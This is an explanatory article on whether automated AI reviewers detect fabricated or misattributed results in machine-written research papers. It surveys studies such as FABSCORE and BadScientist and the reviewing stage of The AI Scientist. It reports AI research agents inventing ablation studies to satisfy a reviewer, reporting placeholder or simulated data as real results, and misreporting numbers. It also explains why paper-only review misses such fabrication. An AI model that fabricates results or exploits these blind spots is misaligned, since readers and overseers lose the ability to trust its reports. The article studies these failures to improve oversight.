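# Whether automated AI reviewers catch fabricated results in machine-generated papers

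## Machine-written papers, automated review and what counts as a fabricated result

An AI-scientist system is a program built on language models that chooses or receives a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a group of them, that reviews a paper and usually scores it. Both work mainly on machine-learning papers, because experiments in that field run entirely on a computer. When one program writes a paper and another judges it, a number can be published without any person checking that an experiment produced it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether AI reviewers notice fabricated numbers.

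Submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) roughly doubled to nearly 29,000, according to Verma in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). NeurIPS, another large AI conference, warned in 2026 that it might reject 123 position papers unless their authors showed substantial human engagement. AAAI added one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). At the machine-learning conference ICML, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers who were barred from using language models admitted to using one, according to Dudík in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

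### One paper, from idea to review

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, shows how a machine can produce a paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail. The version in *Nature* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) appeared in March.

The system first builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, and searches the literature to discard ideas too close to existing work. Then it writes code. In the variant that starts without a human-written template, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 drafts a plan and a Python script for each experiment, and the system runs the script immediately. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message, marks the attempt as buggy and may return later to repair it. If the script finishes, it saves its measurements to files,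 and the system plots them. The work moves from a first prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablation studies, which remove one component of a method at a time to see what it contributes.

Training a neural network involves chance, for instance in the network's starting values. A random seed is a number that fixes these chance choices, so researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds and report the average. The AI Scientist does the same, and a separate step then writes a script that computes means and standard deviations from the repeated runs without running new experiments. The model keeps notes in the style of an experimental journal and uses them with the plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section. The Automated Reviewer, a component that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, then takes the manuscript's PDF and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a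 decision to accept or reject.

A single accuracy figure is copied from a training run to a file, then into an average, the notes and finally a table in the paper. A language model can change, mislabel or make up the number at any of these steps. The finished PDF doesn't show these steps, but the run's artifacts (its code, data, logs and result files) can. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-up papers to existing work, therefore treats the paper, code and execution logs as one submission and requires the numbers in the paper to trace to log entries.

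### Fabricated results and misattributed numbers

A fabricated result is a reported result that the work done does not support, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is a tool that audits machine-written papers against their code. It counts as fabrication any mismatch between the methods in the paper and what the code does, or between the reported results and those the code produces.

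The law sets a stricter test for human researchers. The US rule for research with Public Health Service support, which the Office of Research Integrity (2025) administers, defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error does not count. The rule uses a separate term, falsification, for changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" to cover much of both, without considering state of mind. That seems right for programs, because a table entry with no experiment behind it misleads readers however it got there.

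In an invented example, a machine-written paper reports that a new image classifier reaches a mean accuracy of 84.2% over five seeds on a test set of 100 images. If the result is genuine, the logs contain five runs with accuracies of 84, 83, 85, 85 and 84%, which average 84.2%. But the same sentence could appear in the paper for four other reasons.

A paper may present results from experiments that were never run. The project folder then holds no training logs, only a script with the accuracy typed in or drawn at random around a chosen value. Chen and colleagues found a case like this among submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as main author. One table listed a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, but the evaluation script fixed a base rate of 0.85 and used a random-number generator to simulate the measurements.

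The five runs may also have happened and averaged 84.2%, but with code that does something other than what the paper describes. For example, the paper might credit the result to a new training objective that the training script never calls. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a re-examination of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*, mentions a paper that describes a model term that the final simulation never applies.

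The reported number may also differ from the log. For example, a paper might report 84.2% when the five runs average 79.6% and 84.2 appears nowhere in the files. In a paper from the automated research system FARS, Chen and colleagues found a claimed difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2.

Finally, 84.2 may be in the files, but as the mean accuracy of the older classifier used as the baseline. A number is misattributed when a run did produce it but the paper assigns it to a different experiment, metric or model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found a paper that credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992, which was the baseline's score in the files. They also found a single seed's result presented as the average over seeds.

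Misattribution is probably not rare. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled a sample of numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones existed somewhere in the agent's own files. They reserve "fabrication" for numbers that no run produced, because the two faults need different checks. Searching the files for 84.2 would expose it if it were invented, but not if it were misattributed. Under the broader definition, a misattributed number is also a fabricated result, because the work does not support the claim as written. Rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

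Other cases are also hard to classify. One paper in the same benchmark claimed ten seeds when only nine had run, which is a false statement about real work and very different from an invented experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that a number missing from the files is not proof of invention, because a program may compute a value and never save it.

A program can fabricate results without being designed to deceive. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-scientist systems under pressure to complete a task, cites log analyses of agents that generated placeholder data after their code failed, then reported results as if the analysis had worked. Review can also create pressure to fabricate. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer criticized a paper for having too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score rose. Explicitly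 telling the agent not to invent data was not enough unless it also had enough real results to work from.

### Three questions about one paper

Whether a paper reads as sound, whether it contains an error, and whether the reported work happened are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A good answer to one is little help in answering the others.

If some of the test images had leaked into the classifier's training data, its five genuine runs averaging 84.2% would still trace to logs, but the conclusion would be worthless. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI-scientist systems for faults of this sort: leaked data, badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics, and picking which results to report after seeing them. These are errors in work that took place. The invented ablation studies never took place, yet they made the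 paper look more thorough, and its text need not contain any inconsistency. A clumsy paper, on the other hand, can report real runs.

Lee and colleagues judge integrity, completeness and scientific merit independently, and 114 of their 135 machine-written submissions failed on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn that a number with a clear source in the files can still come from a poor experiment.

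Some studies compare an AI reviewer's scores with those of human referees, which mostly tests whether they agree on how sound a paper seems. In others, researchers plant errors in genuine papers and measure whether the reviewer spots something wrong in the text. Neither kind of study shows that a reviewer can tell whether the reported experiments were run.

### Paper-only and artifact-based review

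A reviewer can only judge the material it receives. In paper-only review, that is the manuscript. In artifact-based review, the reviewer can also read the code, data, logs and result files, and can sometimes run the code.

A reviewer with tools can still be paper-only. The AAAI system had web search and a Python interpreter for testing mathematics and snippets of code, but its input was the submitted PDF, so it had no logs to compare with the tables. FABSCORE is artifact-based. Its coding agent extracts each numerical claim from the paper, looks for contradictions in the code and stored logs, and runs the code if reading isn't enough to settle whether the claim holds.

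Paper-only review can still catch some fabricated results. If the classifier paper prints the five separate accuracies and they do not average 84.2%, a reviewer can find the mismatch by recalculating the mean. Sometimes a reviewer can show that a mean is impossible even without the separate accuracies. With 100 test images, each run scores a whole percentage, so the mean of five runs must be a multiple of 0.2, and a reported 84.3% is impossible. (Psychologists use a check of this kind, the GRIM test, on reported averages.) But 84.2% passes even if no runs took place, and a carefully invented result will usually pass too.

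Artifacts help only if a reviewer examines the right ones. A script that generates fake accuracies can also write them to a results file that matches the paper's table exactly, so only reading the code would reveal the fabrication. To catch a misattributed number, the reviewer has to check it against the particular run the paper describes. Other claims can't be checked because files are missing or the experiments take too long to repeat, so an audit needs a verdict of "unverifiable" alongside "supported" and "fabricated". Luo and colleagues nonetheless recommend that journals and conferences require artifacts with AI-generated papers, and a reviewer probably has no other way to establish that an experiment ran.

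### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

Three figures describe how well a reviewer finds faults. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers contain a fabricated result and that an AI reviewer flags 230 papers, some of them wrongly:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains a fabricated result | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Does not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

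The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of faulty papers that the reviewer flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound papers that it flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 150 of 230, or about 65%.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that flags every paper detects every faulty one. Precision depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 20 of the 1,000 papers were faulty, the same reviewer would flag 15 of them along with 98 sound ones, and its precision would drop to 13%.

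A detector with high precision can also miss many fabrications. Chen and colleagues had human experts check the fabrications that FABSCORE reported in 30 papers. When FABSCORE used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its coding agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. When it used GPT-5.4, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. The GPT-5.4 version was less precise but found nearly twice as many confirmed fabrications. If the two versions divided the papers into claims in roughly the same way, the Claude version found at most about half of the fabrications in those papers. Its true detection rate is unknown because nobody searched the papers exhaustively for fabrications that both versions missed.

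All three figures can be calculated for single claims or for whole papers, and the choice changes the result. Chen and colleagues classed 21.2% of the claims in 144 machine-written papers as fabricated, yet over 70% of the 54 conference submissions among them contained at least one fabricated claim. Studies also differ in what they count as a hit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that certifies numbers as traceable, so its precision of 92% is the share of certified numbers that have the right source. This figure doesn't measure how often the checker was right to withhold certification, and most of the numbers it declined to certify turned out to be traceable too.

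## How the reviewing stage of an AI-scientist system works and what it can see

The AI Scientist has had two reviewers. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The version in *Nature* uses o4-mini, a 2025 model. Both reviewers read only the manuscript, although the system has just produced the artifacts behind it.

### From manuscript to verdict

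The 2024 reviewer converts the PDF to raw text. This step loses the plots, so the model, GPT-4o, receives only each figure's caption and the sentences about it. The program then sends the model the text with the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, a review form and one example review. The program also instructs the model to be critical, and to reject the paper if it is bad or the model is unsure.

The review form has fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and limitations. It also has ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a confidence rating and a decision. No field covers whether the reported experiments took place. The soundness rating comes closest, but the model has to infer it from the manuscript's own account of the work.

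The model then rereads its review and tries to improve it, in up to five rounds of reflection. It receives no new evidence during these rounds.

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce different reviews. The system therefore generates five reviews and prompts the model to merge them in the role of an area chair, the conference official who weighs the referees' reports. The prompt for this step contains the five reviews and the guidelines, but not the paper. The system accepts a paper if its overall score is 6 ("weak accept") or higher. Lu and colleagues chose 6 because it is roughly the average score of accepted papers. Each review cost between $0.25 and $0.50.

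Yamada and colleagues kept the five reviews and the area chair, which now makes the final decision. They dropped the example review, the reflection rounds and the instruction to reject when unsure. Reflection had improved GPT-4o's accuracy by about two percentage points in 2024, while combining reviews had made little difference. With o4-mini, combining five reviews was the only technique that improved every measure, although the margins of error were around ten points. The team tried giving the reviewer the figures, but that didn't improve its decisions overall. The final version doesn't search the literature either.

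The team withheld the experiment logs from the automated reviewer to make a fair comparison with human referees, who usually judge only the final paper. But the team suggests that access to the logs could improve the reviews.

### Accuracy against human decisions

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances, so both teams tested their reviewers on its papers. Their human benchmark came from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which the organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The teams treated one committee's decision as the right answer and the other's as a prediction of it.

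Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing and rejecting every paper both score about 50%.

| Reviewer | Papers | Accepted papers it accepted | Rejected papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4o with threshold of 6 | ICLR 2022 | 61% | 69% | 65% |
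| o4-mini | ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 55% | 69% |
| o4-mini | ICLR 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The 2025 papers postdate o4-mini's training data, so the model could not have memorized the decisions. On these papers it matched the human benchmark in balanced accuracy, but it rejected fewer than half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the second NeurIPS committee rejected 83% of those the first had rejected. The comparison is rough because the two conferences had different submissions. For a tool meant to catch faults, the share of bad papers it rejects matters more than its balanced accuracy.

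Yamada and colleagues also report that o4-mini beat the human committees on the F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of a reviewer's acceptances, by 0.67 on the 2025 papers to the humans' 0.49. But F1 tends to rise with the share of papers that deserve acceptance. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 test papers, while the first NeurIPS committee had accepted 27%. A reviewer that accepted all the 2025 papers would have scored 0.61.

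The 2024 study has a similar problem. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score for each paper, while the scores of two individual referees correlated at 0.14 with each other. Both correlations are low, and the comparison favours the model because an average is less noisy than a single score.

Small changes to the prompt also greatly affected how strict the reviewer was. When the team told o4-mini to reject papers if uncertain, the share of ICLR-rejected papers that it accepted fell from 45% to 18%. But the share of ICLR-accepted papers that it rejected rose from 15% to 41%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. Strictness also differs between models. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, so Lu and colleagues had to raise its threshold to 8.

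The teams chose the automated reviewer's model, prompt and threshold by how well its decisions matched human decisions to accept or reject ICLR papers. Nobody had labelled those papers by whether their results were true, and a committee can accept invented results or reject true ones because they're dull. A reviewer that predicted every decision correctly would therefore accept every fabricated paper that had fooled the committee.

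The test also used original submissions for the rejected papers but final versions for the accepted ones, which their authors had been able to revise after review. The reviewer may have told the two groups apart partly by their polish.

Evaluations of later systems have used similar measures. The review agent in *LLM-REVal* (2025) correctly predicted 73.7% of decisions on 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. The sample included only rejected papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and accepted papers with scores of 6 to 9, so it left out many of the hard cases in the middle. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI reviewer guides a paper through up to five revisions, and a judge compared its reviews with those of other automated reviewers for accuracy, depth and usefulness. The paper warns that a better research agent won't make this loop reliable if the reviewer rewards the wrong changes. A review can also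 be accurate and useful even when the experiments reported in the manuscript were never run.

This matters for claims about progress because developers use such reviewers to measure their own systems. Yamada and colleagues found that the o4-mini reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced by newer language models, and concluded that paper quality was improving. They may well be right, but better writing could produce the same trend. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, labels the 2024 system's reported threshold crossings as automated-review outcomes. It also lists CycleResearcher, a system that writes long papers with simulated experiments and measures them partly by simulated acceptance.

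### Figure checks and Agent Laboratory

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the version of the system that works without a human-written code template and adds a model that can process images. While experiments are running, this model inspects each plot, and the system marks an attempt as faulty for problems such as a missing legend or a misleading plot. During writing, the model receives a screenshot of each figure with its caption and the passages that mention it. It checks that the figure, caption and text agree, and looks for duplicate figures.

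These checks can catch a caption that describes the wrong curve, but they can't establish where the curve came from, because a plot of invented data can still match its caption.

Other parts of The AI Scientist do see the experiments. In the 2026 version, OpenAI's o3 criticizes the code after each script runs, and another model chooses which experiments to continue. The final reviewer gets none of this material.

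Agent Laboratory, a research assistant made of several language-model agents, divides the work in a similar way. As *Agent Laboratory* (2025) explains, one model scores each experimental program from 0 to 1 after reading the research plan, the code and its output. That score measures how well the program follows the plan. A different component, adapted from The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer, scores drafts of the paper while another module edits them. Three reviewer agents then assess the finished report, and an agent in the role of a PhD student decides whether to stop or return to an earlier stage. (A table in Luo and colleagues lists Agent Laboratory as having no peer-review stage, perhaps because these reviews happen inside the writing process.)

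Ten volunteer PhD students reviewed 15 papers that Agent Laboratory had written without human help. Their average overall scores were 3.5 out of 10 for papers produced with GPT-4o, 3.8 with o1-mini and 4.0 with o1-preview. The automated reviewer's overall scores averaged 2.3 points higher, at about 6, which is the acceptance threshold in The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer. The automated reviewer also rated the papers' clarity higher, giving 3.6 out of 4 compared with the students' 2.4.

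In one case, the automated reviewer gave 7 out of 10 to a paper by o1-mini on whether language models are sensitive to word order, praised its "comprehensive experimental design" and recommended acceptance. The students rated the quality of the paper's experiments 2.5 out of 5.

The reviewer's accuracy on ICLR papers, most of them presumably by people, evidently didn't carry over to these. Selection may be part of the reason. If a system keeps the edits that raise a reviewer's score, it will keep some that exploit the reviewer's mistakes, and the final score will be too high. The sample is small, however, and *MLR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI research agents, found much closer agreement. On machine-written papers, the gap between a model judge's scores and human scores was not statistically significantly larger than the gap between two humans' scores. So automated scores aren't always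 inflated, but the model and the humans can also agree because both believed an invented table.

### The paper that passed workshop review

In 2025, The AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop on negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The organizers agreed to the test and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were written by AI, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as they had planned. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The developers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

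People chose what to submit but did not edit the text, code or results. For the successful paper, they picked one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 manuscripts. They also checked that the code ran and implemented the idea. Humans therefore carried out an artifact-based review before the workshop's referees saw anything.

With its usual prompt, the o4-mini reviewer rated all three papers below the bar for a top conference. After the team adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, the reviewer rated one paper above the bar, the same one the workshop's reviewers had favoured. This agreement is weak evidence because it covers only three papers and came after the team adjusted the prompt.

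The successful paper tested a method meant to help a neural network combine familiar parts into new expressions, and reported that it didn't help. The developers read the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the program had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. They also found that the method acted on the network's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol), but the paper's unclear description could make readers think it acted on the hidden states (the network's internal memory).

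One of the workshop referees did misread it that way, describing the method as penalizing changes in the hidden state, and still recommended acceptance. Neither of the two reviews the developers published mentions the duplicated data. The referees did notice problems visible in the text, including a weak explanation of why the method should work and tests on only one type of network.

The experiments behind the paper did run, but the developers had to open the code to find the duplicated data.

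### Two papers with identical text

The limit on paper-only review follows from what the reviewer receives:

1. The reviewer's output depends on the manuscript, its fixed instructions and some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Suppose two papers have exactly the same text. Behind one are five training runs with a mean accuracy of 84.2%. Behind the other is a script with 84.2 typed into it. The reviewer gets the same input both times, so it is equally likely to flag either paper.
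3. It can therefore flag fabricated papers more often than genuine ones only if their texts tend to differ.
4. Any detection better than chance must come from such differences, which might be contradictions, impossible values or missing details.

To state the same argument formally, let *r(t)* be the probability that the reviewer flags a text *t*. The detection rate is the average of *r(t)* over the texts of fabricated papers, and the false-alarm rate is its average over the texts of genuine ones. If fabricated and genuine papers have the same distribution of texts, the two rates are equal. Otherwise, the gap between the rates is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

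For example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 fabricated papers and 50 of 1,000 genuine ones contain an arithmetical contradiction, and that their texts are otherwise indistinguishable. A reviewer that flags only the papers with contradictions has a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. To catch more fabricated papers, it must also flag papers without contradictions. If it flags half of those at random, the detection rate rises to 65% and the false-alarm rate to 52.5%, which narrows the gap between the two rates from 25 percentage points to 12.5.

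Reflection and repeated sampling can't get around this limit because every round uses the same text, though they may help the reviewer find a contradiction it would otherwise have missed. A stronger model may also recognize that a reported accuracy is implausible for a certain dataset when o4-mini might not. But once a reviewer has found everything in the text that separates the two groups, a better model can't improve on it.

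Reviewers can look beyond the manuscript by searching the web, and they might know that a particular AI-scientist system often invents results. Knowing a system's record justifies more suspicion of all its papers, but it doesn't help distinguish one of them from another. A web search helps only if it finds something about the particular paper, such as a public code repository, and then the reviewer is no longer relying on the paper alone.

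A reviewer could also write its own code and repeat the experiment. That would be good evidence about whether the result is true, but weaker evidence about whether the authors ran any experiment, because an invented number can happen to be right and a genuine experiment can fail to replicate.

### Traces that fabrication leaves in the text

Seeing only the manuscript limits a reviewer less if real fabrications often leave traces in it. The AI Scientist studies give examples but no rate. To measure the rate, researchers would have to identify fabricated results from the artifacts, then give readers only the manuscripts and count how many fabrications they spot.

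Lu and colleagues closely examined one paper from the 2024 system, a study of image-generation methods applied to simple two-dimensional shapes. The main results matched the logs, but the paper described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better, a mistake visible in the text. The paper also stated that the experiments ran on Nvidia V100 chips when they had run on H100s. The system had no information about its hardware and made up the detail, but "V100" looks ordinary in a machine-learning paper.

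The automated review of that paper recommended rejection with a score of 5. It criticized the simple datasets, high computing requirements and small number of ablation studies. It did not list the supposed improvement as a weakness, even though a trace of the problem was available to the reviewer. It also asked for a clearer explanation of an "autoencoder aggregator", although the code changes that Lu and colleagues printed contain no autoencoder.

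Missing detail is a less reliable sign. Another paper from the 2024 system proposed a method for adapting a language model to different writing styles, but it didn't explain where the style labels used in training came from. The code appeared to assign them at random at every step. The omission was a clue, but honest authors often leave out details, so a reviewer that treated every gap as a sign of fabrication would wrongly flag many papers. This paper also scored 5, the joint highest among ten that Lu and colleagues selected.

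Some fabrications leave no obvious trace. Early versions of the 2024 system sometimes invented tables of ablation results because the writing instructions required ablations even when the system hadn't run any. The misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found are also hard to spot, because a baseline's score still looks plausible beside the name of a new method. A paper that reports ten seeds when the system ran only nine may contain no inconsistencies.

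Better writing models will probably leave fewer traces of fabrication. The 2024 system had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger, which caused visible mistakes. Its successors check figures against captions and revise the manuscript repeatedly. The instructions for these revisions forbid invented results, which may prevent some fabrication, but the revisions remove inconsistencies whether or not the reported experiments were run.

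Putting a reviewer inside the writing loop could make fabrication harder to catch, because the writing agent can fix only the appearance of a problem the reviewer points out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes a writing agent that responded to reviewer criticism by inventing ablation studies, which hid the original weakness behind made-up results.

There are reasons to expect some traces of fabrication to survive. Reviewers are improving too, and a stronger one can recalculate more of a paper's numbers. A long paper with many tables also has more places where a writing model can introduce contradictions, and conferences could make these harder to avoid by asking for the result of every seed. But a program can produce the numbers with a random-number generator, as with the simulated success rates that Chen and colleagues found. A script that draws five accuracies at random and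 averages them will produce a table whose arithmetic is correct.

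## Telling invented papers from genuine ones by reading the text

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers can spot invented research from the text alone. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a set of papers meant to look convincing, making up the data and figures without running any experiments. It produced six versions of the set, each with four papers on each of 25 machine-learning topics, for about 600 papers in all. Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers using the same scoring form and saw only the manuscript.

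### Setting the bar for acceptance

Jiang and colleagues used 200 submissions to ICLR 2025 to decide which scores should count as acceptance. They chose the papers so that the mix of human scores and decisions matched the full pool. The three models scored each paper, and the program averaged their scores. The team then set two thresholds, 7 and 6.667 out of 10. At 7, the panel accepts roughly the same share of submissions as the conference did (31.7%). They chose the looser threshold because papers scoring at least that high had an estimated 50% or better chance of acceptance by the human referees.

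The two thresholds, average scores of 7 and 6.667, are only one step apart because the average of three whole-number scores moves in steps of a third. A paper scored 7, 7 and 6 passes only the lower one. Depending on the version, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the invented papers at a threshold of 7, and many more, 49% to 82%, at 6.667.

Even at the stricter threshold, invented papers were accepted at least as often as genuine submissions. The comparison is approximate because, with 200 calibration papers, the acceptance rate could be off by about ten percentage points under the study's error bound.

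Accounts of the study differ on the highest rate. *BadScientist*'s project page gives 82.0%, but Jiang and colleagues' abstract in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gives 18%, with no explanation. Since 18 is 100 minus 82, the abstract may give the rejection rate by mistake. The maximum can't be 18% for the results above, where every version exceeded 30%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), a study of how research agents and AI reviewers adapt to each other, still cited 82% in November 2026. It also notes that this figure comes from AI reviews and is not a conference's acceptance rate.

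### Fifty genuine papers and fifty invented ones

High acceptance rates don't show whether the models could have recognized the invented papers if asked, so Jiang and colleagues mixed 50 of these papers with 50 real ICLR 2025 submissions. Each model had to label every paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and quote the lines behind its verdict. It did this as part of an ordinary review in one condition and as its only task in the other.

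| Model | Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | Review and detection | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3 | Detection only | 98% | 84% | 57% |
| o4-mini | Review and detection | 0% | 8% | 46% |
| o4-mini | Detection only | 64% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | Review and detection | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Detection only | 24% | 12% | 56% |

Random guessing would get half the labels right. While writing reviews, o4-mini flagged four genuine papers and no invented ones, and GPT-4.1 flagged none of either. When detection was the only task, o4-mini flagged 37 genuine papers and 32 invented ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 6 genuine papers and 12 invented ones, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

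The o3 model did better. Its percentages in the review condition correspond to 40 of 49 invented papers and 22 of 49 genuine ones, so it apparently failed to label two. The gap between the two rates is 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 54. Jiang and colleagues call detection accuracy barely above chance, which is fair for most of the table but understates o3's result. To beat chance, o3 must have detected differences between the two groups' texts.

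When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 91 of the 100 papers, including 49 of the 50 invented ones and 42 of the 50 genuine ones. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but it probably hadn't become worse at telling the two groups apart.

Suppose that o3 assigns each paper a level of suspicion and flags those above some cutoff. Suppose also that the levels follow a bell curve of the same width in each group. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's perception from their readiness to say yes, then gives the distance between the two groups' averages as

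*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the review condition, *d′* is 0.90 − (−0.13) = 1.03. For detection alone, it is 2.05 − 0.99 = 1.06. The two values are almost the same, so the change of task seems to have lowered o3's cutoff without changing its ability to tell the papers apart. The AI Scientist's o4-mini reviewer changed in much the same way when its prompt told it to reject if uncertain.

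A distance of about 1 means that o3 would rate an invented paper as more suspicious than a genuine one about 77% of the time. That is useful for choosing which papers to check first, but far too unreliable to determine whether a particular paper is genuine.

### What a flag is worth

Half the papers in this test were invented, but the share could be much lower or higher elsewhere. Suppose that o3 reviews 1,000 papers with the rates from its review condition, 81.6% and 44.9%:

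| | If 10% are invented | If 70% are invented |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invented papers flagged | 82 of 100 | 571 of 700 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 404 of 900 | 135 of 300 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17% | 81% |
| Share of unflagged papers that are invented | 4% | 44% |

If 10% of the papers are invented, an editor who checks every paper o3 flags will investigate about five genuine papers for each invented one. If 70% are invented, most of o3's flags are correct, but 44% of the papers it passes are also invented.

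The 81% reflects the makeup of the second pool more than o3's skill, because a paper picked at random from that pool has a 70% chance of being invented. A flag multiplies the odds that a paper is invented by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 81.6/44.9, or about 1.8. In the detection-only condition, the same calculation gives only 1.2. For half the flags in the first pool to be correct, a reviewer with o3's detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 9%, a fifth of o3's 44.9%.

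The 70% is close to the share of machine-written conference submissions in which Chen and colleagues found a fabricated claim. But many of those papers mixed fabricated claims with supported ones, so o3's rates for wholly invented papers may not apply to them.

### Integrity concerns and accepting scores

A reviewer can also notice a problem and recommend the paper anyway. In the main experiment, the prompt didn't ask the reviewers to label papers as fabricated. Instead, GPT-5 read the finished reviews and marked those that raised a concern about integrity. At least one of the three models had raised one for 31% to 52% of the invented papers, depending on the version. Most of the concerns came from o3, while o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each raised them for fewer than 9% of papers in every version. (The percentages fit totals of 85 to 88 papers per version, not 100, so some papers seem to be missing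 from this count.)

Many of the reviews that raised an integrity concern still gave the paper an accepting score, which Jiang and colleagues call a conflict between concern and acceptance. They report that o4-mini gave accepting scores to 100% of the papers it had flagged in three of the six versions, but it flagged only about two to five papers in each of those three. Across all six versions, the percentages imply that o4-mini gave accepting scores to about 22 of the 27 papers it had flagged, GPT-4.1 to about 11 of 22, and o3 to about 61 of 179. The o3 rate, about a third, is the most informative because it covers the most papers.

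One likely reason is that an integrity concern is only one comment in a long review, and nothing in the procedure requires the model to lower its score. Averaging can then dilute a score that the model does lower. If o3 gives a paper 5 because the results look invented and the other two models give it 8, the average is 7 and the paper passes. (The study's theorem on averaging covers random variation in scores, not concerns that fail to affect them.)

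Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. Flags would then affect the acceptance decision, but at o3's false-alarm rate, 45% of genuine papers would also go to the senior reviewer.

Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, varied the soundness of papers' reasoning under controlled conditions and found that flaws in the research logic had no significant effect on the automatic reviews. A rule linking flags to scores can't help when the reviewer doesn't flag the fault.

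Asking reviewers to look for fabrication made them raise concerns about more papers, but it didn't make them stricter. When Jiang and colleagues added the labelling task to the ordinary review, the share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%. The share that the panel accepted also rose, from 28% to 44% at a threshold of 7 and from 37% to 58% at a threshold of 6.667.

This result doesn't show that more invented papers were accepted. The comparison appears to use the mixed set of 50 genuine and 50 invented papers, the only set the team describes for its tests of countermeasures. The concern rates before the change fit this reading, since they correspond to a total of 89 papers, more than the 50 invented ones. Because the team doesn't break down the acceptances by group, all 16 extra papers accepted at the stricter threshold could have been genuine, in which case the reviews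 had improved.

The mixed set also gives a reason to doubt that the integrity concerns reflect real detection. After the change, reviewers raised at least one concern about 86 of the 100 papers, which must include at least 36 of the 50 genuine ones. Even before the change, they raised concerns about 57% of the papers, a higher rate than in any of the six versions made up entirely of invented papers. Taken at face value, this means the reviewers questioned the integrity of genuine papers at least as often as that of invented ones. But the two experiments may have differed in some other way, since the panel also accepted fewer papers from the mixed set than the earlier results would suggest.

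GPT-5 may also have counted fairly mild criticism as an integrity concern. It found such concerns in 84 of o3's reviews, but o3 marked 62 papers as at risk of fabrication when it had to choose a label. If many of these concerns were routine complaints, such as missing details, an accepting score in the same review is less contradictory than it seems.

### Machine-written text and deliberate invention

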